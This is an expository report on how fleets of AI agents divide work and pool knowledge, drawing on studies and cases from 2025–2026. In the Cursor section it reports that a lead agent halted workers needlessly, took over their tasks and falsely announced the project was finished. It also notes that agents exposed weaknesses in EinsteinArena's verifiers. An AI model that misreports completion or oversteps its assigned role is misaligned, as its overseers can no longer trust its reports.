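Experts often can't explain how they do their work. Pathways AI points to research on this *tacit knowledge*, which has generally found that even careful, structured interviews fail to capture most of it in writing. If agents acquire skills of this kind, those skills won't appear on a shared board, and the fleet may never learn what makes its best instances good. Patel's example of saxophone students who can't learn to play from each other's notes illustrates the same objection.

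The objection applies a little differently to agents with fixed weights. Whatever such an instance has learned since it started must be in its context or its files, because nothing else about it has changed. Forking the instance and copying its files can therefore pass on everything it has learned. But other instances that are busy with their own work can't take in a whole second history, so they need a summary, which may well leave out the tacit part. If a skill can be learned only through training, an instance with fixed weights won't acquire it and so can't share it.

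One reply is to share recorded examples instead of advice. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes complete records of an agent's actions as the most detailed form of experience, but says they depend heavily on context and don't generalise well. That fits Kim and colleagues' finding that raw transcripts helped less than general insights. Privacy also makes examples harder to share. *XferAgent* removes task-specific details before agents share their experience, but a good example may need those details.

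Agents can also share finished work. Qu and colleagues' agents could build on each other's code without knowing how the others had come up with it. But an agent that reuses code doesn't gain the skill that produced it, so it may still be unable to do equally well on a new problem.

A fleet can also train skills into the copies' weights and merge the copies regularly. Pathways AI says merging often preserves much of what each copy learned, but it lists other obstacles besides catastrophic forgetting. Good work is hard to reward when it is hard to score, and reinforcement learning needs so much data that one user's work may teach a model very little. Combining data from many users would help with this shortage, but Pathways AI predicts that security and privacy will prevent merging between companies. Companies also like to use models from several providers. Claude and ChatGPT can read the same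 notes, but each would need its own training.

The objection is weaker in coding, where much of what agents discover is already text. It is strongest for work such as negotiation or product design, where summaries probably leave out the most and there is the least to train on.

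## Dividing work among copies

Every fleet needs a way to decide which agent does what. The method also affects how agents pool knowledge, because it determines which agents learn of a discovery and how soon.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a fleet has to work out whether two companies should merge.

*Independent workers* are an isolated fleet. At the start, the operator gives every agent the whole question or a fixed part of it, and at the end a program collects their answers. The first problems are usually duplicated work and uncorrected mistakes.

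A *central coordinator*, or orchestrator, is an agent that splits the question into parts, such as company filings, regulatory news and running costs, and assigns each part to a worker. It then compares the workers' reports, assigns any further work and writes the answer. A worker's discovery reaches the others only if the coordinator passes it on. The coordinator is often the first part of the system to fail, because it has to keep track of all the workers' tasks and can become a bottleneck.

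With *peers on a shared board*, no agent is in charge. Each one reads the board, claims a piece of work, posts what it finds so that all the others can use it at once, and looks for more work. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a preview feature of this kind in the company's Antigravity coding tool, where named agents split up a task and coordinate on a message board while a verifier checks their work. Peers can also make up their own rules, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. At first, peers tend to do the same job or edit the same file, or they all leave the hardest job to someone else.

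In a *mixture*, a coordinator assigns the work, but the workers can also message each other. The agent reading the filings could directly tell the one studying costs about a hidden debt. This takes many more messages, and workers can receive conflicting requests.

### Google's comparison

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from Google and MIT, compared these four arrangements with a single agent. It tested nine models on four sets of tasks and eight models on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Most teams had three workers. The newest models in the main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

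The table gives average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks. The peers in this study debated in rounds and then reached a consensus, instead of posting on a board.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent workers | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
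| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read filings while another reads the news. A single agent working through the same sources in order often ran out of turns before it had looked at enough of them. Crafting is poorly suited to division, since one agent can look up the recipe, move the ingredients into place and make the item. When a coordinator split up this work, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and the third did all the useful work. Even the best team, a mixed one, succeeded on only 35% of the crafting tasks.

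Communication between agents also left fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. Every arrangement had about 4,800 reasoning tokens in total. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with a coordinator took 27.7, and a mixture took 44.3, so the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn and the mixture had roughly 110.

In this study, a program joined the independent workers' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so their poor results don't count against isolated fleets in general. An operator with a verifier can test each answer and keep one that works, as happened in most of the isolated fleets described earlier.

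### How far errors spread

The study's best-known numbers are for "error amplification", which Kim and Liu (2026) describe as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. Their company post about an earlier version of the study, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, reports that independent workers amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator only 4.4 times. The full paper adds figures of 7.8 for peers and 5.1 for mixtures.

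The paper defines these figures as extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from the text the agents produced. The figures don't mean that independent workers gave 17 times as many wrong answers. It is hard to see what the measure means for workers who never coordinate, and the paper reports no coordination failures for them. The teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

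The paper's breakdown by type of error is more useful. Teams with a coordinator lost track of a necessary fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, which supports the idea that a coordinator catches some mistakes when it compares reports. Mixtures had the most trouble coordinating, with misunderstandings or conflicting assignments in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.2% for peers and 1.8% for teams with a coordinator.

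### The 45% threshold

Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose a rule for when to use a team. If a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse, because there is less room for improvement while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

The number comes from two terms in an equation that the researchers fitted to all 260 results:

0.040 × *A* − 0.236 × *P* × *A*

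Here *A* grows with the number of agents and *P* is the single agent's success rate. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average. Adding agents stops helping when the two terms cancel, at *P* = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%.

This is weak evidence for a precise threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other number were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second term also stops being statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same set of tasks. The full equation, with 20 parameters, explains 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to, compared with 36% for a version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents.

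The rule did better in a direct check, correctly predicting whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a set of tasks. Each pairing had only 20 tasks, so the individual scores are uncertain by about 20 points either way. Three newer models also fitted the pattern on web research. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. But the equation wrongly predicted for each of the three that a mixture would be the best arrangement.

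The threshold has exceptions in both directions. Teams of peers did better than a single agent at office work, even though a single agent already scored 63%. On a set of command-line tasks, a single agent scored 34% and a team with a coordinator scored 28%. On Lyu and colleagues' database task, GPT-5.6 Sol was already just above the threshold alone, but subagents still helped it a great deal.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers, using six models, and published their plan in advance. The team had a coordinator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the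 two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The poor result is partly due to how this particular team was set up. Its coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full test. Their data also can't show whether teams help less as single agents improve. Customer service is hard for any team because only one agent can talk to the customer.

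A success rate of 45% is therefore a weak guide to whether a team will help. Better guides are probably whether the job has parts that agents can finish without waiting for each other, and whether those parts are large enough to justify the effort of explaining them.

### Eighty agents building a game

Software can be built in parts, but the parts have to fit together. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), fleets of 10 to 80 agents each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. Anthropic had found agents easier to organise in a search for software vulnerabilities, where one agent's mistake didn't spoil another's work.

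The researchers tried five Claude models and three prompts. The first prompt told the agents to form teams, the second listed the teams to form, and the third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces, and they ran too fast for a person to play.

The models differed in how they worked together, which Anthropic measured in two ways. To change the shared code, an agent opens a *pull request*, a proposal that others can review before merging it into the main version. One measure, the *merged fraction*, is the share of these proposals that were merged by the end.

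*Code sharing* measures how much agents work on the same files. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is the average across files, weighted by the share of each file it wrote. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Its code sharing is 10% for the first and 90% for the second, so its overall score is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. An agent scores zero if it is the only author of every file it works on.

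Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often edited the same files and made conflicting changes, which led them to abandon their work. In fleets of 80, the Sonnet agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus agents opened 980, but both completed few of them. The fraction of pull requests merged fell steeply as the fleets grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, largely because the typical agent stayed within its own files. Two agents that never edit the same file can't produce conflicting edits, but they can still write a combat system and an inventory that don't work together, and the fraction of proposals merged doesn't measure that. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merged fraction with a fair amount of shared code. Its games were poor too, so neither measure is a good guide to the quality of the product.

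Keeping to separate files also has a drawback when the agents don't know each other's plans. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents each wrote part of a program from an incomplete description. Their combined code scored about 32 points lower on average than code written by one agent, and the gap was similar for Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. A single agent at least fills in the missing details the same way throughout. The Bun project's shared guide and table probably helped prevent this problem.

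### Locks, planners and workers at Cursor

In early 2026 Cursor used hundreds of agents to write a web browser from scratch. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company began with equal agents and one shared file. Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Before changing the file, an agent had to take a *lock*, a marker that keeps others out until its holder removes it.

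Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. They spent most of their time waiting, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor then let any agent read the file, and rejected a change only if the file had been altered since the agent last read it. That removed the queue, but with nobody responsible for the whole project, the agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult work.

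The next design gave agents different roles. A planner set out the work, a lead agent handed it to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to continue. This solved many of the problems, but no round could end until its slowest worker finished. Cursor then dropped the separate planner and the judge and gave their jobs to the lead agent, as Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. The lead agent now had too much to do, and it stopped workers for no reason, did their tasks itself and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

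The final system works as follows:

1. A main planner takes responsibility for the whole project and creates tasks, but writes no code.
2. If part of the project is too big, the planner gives it to a subplanner, which can create subplanners of its own.
3. A worker takes one task and completes it in its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers.
4. The worker adds its changes to the shared code and sends its planner a report of what it did, what it learned and what worries it.
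5. The planner uses the reports to create new tasks.

Workers therefore report their findings to the planner, and the findings return to workers as instructions or code. This keeps reading to a minimum, because a planner sees only the reports from its own part of the project. But a worker that finds a useful trick can't tell other workers directly, so the trick spreads only if a planner sees that it would be useful elsewhere.

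Cursor also let agents submit code with some mistakes. When every change had to be perfect, one typo could stop the entire fleet, because agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's fixes. Allowing a small, steady number of errors let work continue, though the code then needed a final repair before release. Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work because it had become a bottleneck for hundreds of workers.

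The system ran for a week without help and made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. It wrote over a million lines of code, but Cursor never meant the browser for public use and expected it to have faults. Nobody ran a single agent or an isolated fleet on the same project for comparison. The successive designs are still useful evidence of what goes wrong, because each one fixed a problem Cursor had seen in the previous one.

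### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, got good results from equal agents that used locks to avoid working on the same task. He had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system.

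The agents divided the work without a coordinator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with everyone else's and deleted the file. A fresh instance then started on another task.

These locks probably worked better than Cursor's because each covered only one task, so 16 agents could each hold one at the same time. Cursor's agents all had to wait for the same lock. Git also handled competing claims automatically, which left the agents fewer ways to make mistakes.

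Tests largely took the place of a coordinator. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could choose a different one to fix, and it knew it was done when that test passed. Agents could also run a quick sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. An agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could tell when it had broken something. Samples varied between agents, so together they covered more of the tests.

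The agents could no longer divide the work when they tried to compile the core of Linux, because that was one huge test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got round this by using the new compiler for a random selection of the files and GCC, an established compiler, for most of them. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve the files in the selection. Agents with different selections found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

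A better test let the 16 agents split a job they previously couldn't. Adding agents or a message board wouldn't have done that, since all 16 already knew about the bug.

Carlini also told some agents to specialise, for example in removing duplicate code or writing documentation. The compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites, but it produced slow code and still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. There was no comparison run with one agent on the same budget, so it is unclear how much the other 15 added beyond speed.

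Teams of equal agents may also work better when the models are stronger. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found that strong models did best when they organised themselves, while weaker ones did better with a fixed structure. The strong models were better at judging when they had nothing useful to contribute.

### Training agents to coordinate

People designed all of the systems above by trial and error. Prompts for Anthropic's research tool, for example, specified the agents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that training will make such instructions unnecessary, just as developers no longer have to tell models to think step by step. Epoch AI expects this because AI companies have the computing power to train agents for teamwork, and because an agent working on a task has more information about how to divide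 it than someone writing a prompt in advance.

The argument depends on teams of agents being worth the money. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's team of research agents outscored a single agent by 90% on the company's own test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. It also accepts that teams help much less when all parts of a task need the same background, though it believes most economically important work can be divided.

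Within six months, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a model trained in roughly this way. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the coordinator learns through reinforcement learning to divide a task and start subagents, while the subagents' weights stay fixed. Training them all together would make it hard to tell which ones to reward, because a team can reach the right answer even if one subagent did badly, or fail even if most did well. With the subagents fixed, the coordinator can treat their reports like results from any other tool, and only its own decisions need to be rewarded or penalized.

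The reward for each attempt has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ × *r*_parallel + λ₂ × *r*_finish + *r*_perf

The last part, *r*_perf, scores the result. A coordinator trained on this score alone tends to do everything itself, so *r*_parallel gives credit for starting subagents. The coordinator could earn that credit by starting dozens of pointless subagents, so *r*_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counts.

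Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt, measured in *critical steps*. The count for each stage is the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the coordinator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 steps rather than the total of 53. Adding five more subagents with short jobs doesn't change the count, but splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps reduces it to 16. The coordinator therefore learns to look for the job that is delaying the whole stage.

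According to Kimi's announcement, the model can run up to 100 subagents. On searches that required collecting many separate facts, the trained team was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items without including wrong ones rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. But these searches are also the easiest tasks to divide. Critical steps measure time and not total work, so 100 subagents count the same as one if they work equally long. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), calls Kimi's training the clearest published example of its kind but says Moonshot released too little detail for others to reproduce it.

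Kimi's subagents don't learn to work with each other, and they depend on the coordinator to pass on what the others find. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) trains a group without a coordinator. Agents bid for the next turn, and each learns how to act and how to bid from the group's results. An agent should learn to bid high when it has something useful to do and low otherwise. In a crafting game, adding agents to a trained group improved its results without further training. But bidding decides who acts next, so it doesn't by itself let many agents work at the same time.

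## Pooled fleets compared with agents working alone

Large fleets produced some of the best-known AI results of 2026, but a pooled fleet's success doesn't show how much the pooling contributed. Measuring that requires running the same model with the same budget on the same search area, once with sharing and once without. Fioresi and colleagues did this with three research teams, and Wang and colleagues did it with up to 100 agents. Google's scaling study also matched budgets, but most of its teams had only three workers. For bigger fleets, usually either no one ran the comparison or the two runs differed in more than sharing.

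### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, came closest to a large controlled test. Anthropic gave 45 instances of Claude Mythos Preview the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each instance had a virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The instances reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new.

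For comparison, Anthropic used its standard method, in which isolated agents each search an assigned section of code. It told these agents to look only in each project's core directories, whereas the fleet with the forum could look anywhere. About half of the flaws the fleet found were outside those directories.

| Search | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet with a forum, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
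| Fleet with a forum, core flaws only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |
| Isolated agents, core only | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

Across all the code, the fleet found flaws at three times the isolated agents' rate. In the core alone, its rate was about one and a half times theirs, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure. The isolated agents found only 21 flaws, so their underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.9 flaws per million tokens, and chance could account for much of the remaining gap.

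The core-only count understates the fleet's rate in the core, though, because it includes tokens the fleet spent on other directories. If half of its tokens went there, the fleet also found core flaws at 9.9 per million tokens, still three times the isolated rate. Anthropic doesn't break down tokens by directory, so the fleet's advantage in the core could be large or close to zero.

Even a clear advantage for the fleet could have two causes, because its agents could both share findings and choose where to search. Two more runs would separate these causes. In the first, isolated agents would search wherever they liked. If they also found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, the freedom to choose would explain the whole difference. They might do worse, because copies of one model could all pick the same promising files without a forum showing which were taken. In the second, a fleet with a forum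 would search only the core, so any advantage it had there would have to come from sharing. The agents with the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which suggests that sharing helped. Anthropic predicts that fleets working this way will eventually beat uncoordinated search.

The isolated agents found 21 flaws, 12 of which the fleet also found. Their search therefore added nine flaws to the fleet's 266, or 1.4 per million tokens. The fleet was still finding flaws at a steady rate, so it would have found about 64 more with the 6.5 million tokens the isolated agents used. Anthropic takes the small overlap as evidence that the two searches complement each other, but an operator with a fixed budget would have done better to keep the fleet running than to run both.

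The overlap also roughly indicates how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, returning it to the water and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Similarly, the fleet found about 133 core flaws, and 12 of the 21 found in the second search were among them. That suggests a total of about 133 × 21/12 = 233 core flaws, about 90 of which neither search found. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the two searches are independent, and searches with the same model tend to find the same flaws.

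The choice of model may matter more than the forum. A fleet of Claude Opus 4.8 agents with the same arrangement found 41 flaws.

### Groups whose members know different facts

A forum helps only if agents post information the others lack and the others take it seriously. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and these facts, taken together across the group, favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

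Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence once it was in one place. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same way, because people either never mention what only they know or don't argue for it once the others agree.

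Since the single agent started with all the facts, this experiment measures how much information agents lose in discussion, rather than comparing pooling with isolation. The loss was large for most of the models, even with four agents and a short list of facts. Agents on a shared board might avoid some of it by posting their evidence before anyone proposes an answer.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

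The largest of these fleets worked on a famous problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, which resolves one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The work went as follows:

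1. On September 1, OpenAI started groups of agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. Agents could send messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. Nearly 100 agents, working together for about 50 hours, solved one of the easier problems. They showed that a flow can break down under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.
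3. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
4. When a further-trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.
5. After the groups had explored different approaches for a while, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to combine the most useful insights from each group into new prompts.
6. A group that had received such prompts, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

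The Navier–Stokes effort produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. Most of the output was therefore agents' own work rather than messages to each other. No agent could have read all the messages, since at 200 tokens each they would fill a million-token context hundreds of times. Codex's summaries were one way around this, since they let a group use another group's ideas without reading its discussion.

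Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, which the software developer Simon Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price.

Information moved between agents through messages within groups, the Euler solution and the combined insights. Any of these could have been essential. But the agents also ran on an unusually strong model, which improved partway through, and there were thousands of them. OpenAI ran no isolated fleet on the problem, so nobody can say how much of the success came from sharing. The groups that didn't find the proof can't serve as a control, because they had different prompts and also shared among themselves.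 Running 100 isolated agents on the Euler problem for 50 hours would show whether the messages mattered there, and it would cost much less than repeating the whole effort.

People also shaped the search. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, assigned the versions, asked for a variety of approaches and decided to concentrate the agents on Navier–Stokes once they saw the Euler solution. The agents did the mathematics, but that last decision was probably important. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

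Some of the direction may have come from outside the company. OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later traced the rumour to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had solved a version of the Euler problem with an external force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, Scientific American reports. He said the model had solved its Euler problem by completely different means, but that the full Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's.

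OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. If a useful idea did reach the agents that way, every copy would have had it in its weights from the start, so the agents wouldn't have got it by pooling what they learned.

### Records set on a public platform

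*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where agents belonging to many different people work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a discussion forum, a leaderboard and a verifier that scores proposed solutions. Agents can download the verifier to test ideas on their own machines, and they can download the best solutions so far to build on their rivals' work.

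By May 2026, two months after its launch, agents had beaten the listed records on 11 of the 15 problems. Many of the gains were tiny, such as a rise from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721 on a problem about spreading points over a sphere. On a problem related to prime numbers, the score rose from 0.921 to 0.995, but the old record came from an AI system, and Bianchi and colleagues say people already knew substantially better solutions.

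The best example of agents building on each other's work is the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows, but the best arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years, then 592, and then 593, which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found. EinsteinArena asked for 594. If each sphere has a radius of 1 and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of spheres *i* and *j*, the score of an arrangement is

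C = Σ max(0, 2 − *d*ᵢⱼ),

added up over all pairs. Spheres that touch or stay apart add nothing, and overlapping spheres add the amount by which their centres are too close. An arrangement is valid only if C is exactly zero.

Early agents reduced the overlap a little at a time and got stuck at a score of about 0.156. An agent called alpha_omega_agents then found a different arrangement that scored 0.0119, and several agents refined it. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, started from the shared arrangement and replaced the scoring formula with a simpler one that standard software could minimise. This cut the error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. KawaiiCorgi noticed that many of the values describing the arrangement were now almost whole numbers, rounded them, and got an exact solution with 594 spheres.

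The record is now 604. In their abstract, Bianchi and colleagues credit the platform with the whole rise from 593, and *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) repeats the claim. But in their main text, Bianchi and colleagues report that the open platform reached 594 and that they then "had agents build on their result" to reach 604. Ten of the 11 added spheres therefore came from a second stage that the researchers started, though sharing played a part because that stage relied on the rounding trick from the first.

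On another problem, about how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, agents improved a bound from 0.9610 to 0.9626. One agent doubled the function's steps to 100,000, four others refined the result, and one of those four then raised the number of steps to 400,000. Each used the previous solution, but a single agent could also have thought of adding more steps. The charts of who borrowed from whom are partly guesswork, because the researchers inferred the links from how similar the solutions were.

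EinsteinArena had no isolated fleet for comparison, and the agents' owners don't have to identify themselves. The agents also run on different models, so their variety may have helped as much as the forum did. The platform does show that much depends on the verifier. An agent could use a stranger's solution safely because it could check the score itself. The organisers had to keep repairing the verifiers as agents exposed weaknesses in them, and the one for the kissing number now calculates to 80 digits.

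### A search through viral DNA

Results in biology can't be checked instantly in this way. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported a discovery in viruses that infect bacteria, made with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents were looking for systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

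Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes a search by agents running on Claude Mythos 5. The agents had one brief and a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent did each task and another checked it, and the agents could add tasks during the search. In 21.5 hours they collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

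News reports described this as a fleet of about 950 agents, a number that comes from the 949 sessions in the whole search. Fewer agents were probably running at any one time, since they kept opening new tasks. The sessions used 215.6 million tokens in total, or about 227,000 each. The Navier–Stokes effort wrote around 600 times as much.

One agent made the discovery while pursuing a tangent. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats. Similar repeats are part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before filing its report. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that a conventional program would have missed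 the repeats, because such programs look only for features specified in advance.

This is good evidence that it helps to have many agents read a lot of data, but much weaker evidence that pooling helps. Earlier agents may have narrowed down where to look, but the crucial observation needed only one agent reading the DNA. A fleet of the same size whose agents shared nothing might well have made it too.

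Nobody knows yet what the system does. Laboratory work showed that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules, but Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that it can edit genes.

Who found it first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had kept unpublished drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes him telling CNN that Anthropic's result is "essentially the same finding". According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), researchers say they had studied these structures since 2022.

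Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He thinks it more likely that the search depended on more human direction and existing knowledge than the company suggests. Anthropic has said it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". If Finkelstein is right, the agents made the search much faster, but people supplied much of the judgement about what to search for.

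### Two million agents that rarely reply

Moltbook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post, comment and vote. If connecting many capable agents were enough to make them better at solving problems, the improvement should appear there. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Superminds Test* by posting questions from accounts that looked like ordinary members.

Researchers posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, for AI agents to discuss. At least one comment gave the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. Answering alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. The discussions scored lower mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments, so this part of the test measures whether agents responded to posts more than how well they reasoned.

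Of the 35 questions that got comments, four received a correct answer from a commenter, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered five correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. More than three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many only praised the question as interesting.

In a small test, Li and colleagues also gave nine models the same 35 questions, first alone and then with the Moltbook comments, after removing any comments that stated an answer. Three models did better with the comments, five did worse and one stayed the same. In total, correct answers fell from 57 to 54 out of 315. The drop is too small to show that the comments did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

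Easier tasks confirmed that the agents could cooperate but seldom tried. In one, the researchers posted 103 school-level mathematics problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Agents responded to only ten of the problems, but 11 of their 12 attempted answers were right. In another, agents had to continue a count by replying to a post with the next number. Of the 50 posts, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the rest followed the sequence.

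Nobody had asked Moltbook's agents to solve these problems, and they gained nothing by solving them. An operator's fleet is instructed to work on a common task, so Moltbook's failure doesn't predict that such a fleet will fail. But the failure shows that access to a shared board is not enough by itself, and that the number of agents on a board is a poor predictor of how much they learn from each other.

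### What separates the cases

| Case | How agents could check a finding | How well the work divides | Who chose the direction | Comparison without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | Review by other agents, then an arbiter | Very well, since each flaw is separate | The agents, within 15 projects | Isolated agents with a smaller budget and search area |
| Navier–Stokes | Agents' own reasoning, then Lean at the end | Approaches divide, but steps of a proof depend on each other | OpenAI's staff chose the problems and moved the agents; agents chose the mathematics | None |
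| EinsteinArena | A public program that scores every solution | Many starting points, but later steps build on earlier ones | Organisers chose the problems; agents and perhaps their owners chose the methods | None |
| Viral DNA | Review by a second agent, then laboratory work | Very well, since agents can examine enzymes separately | Scientists wrote the brief; agents chose which leads to follow | None |
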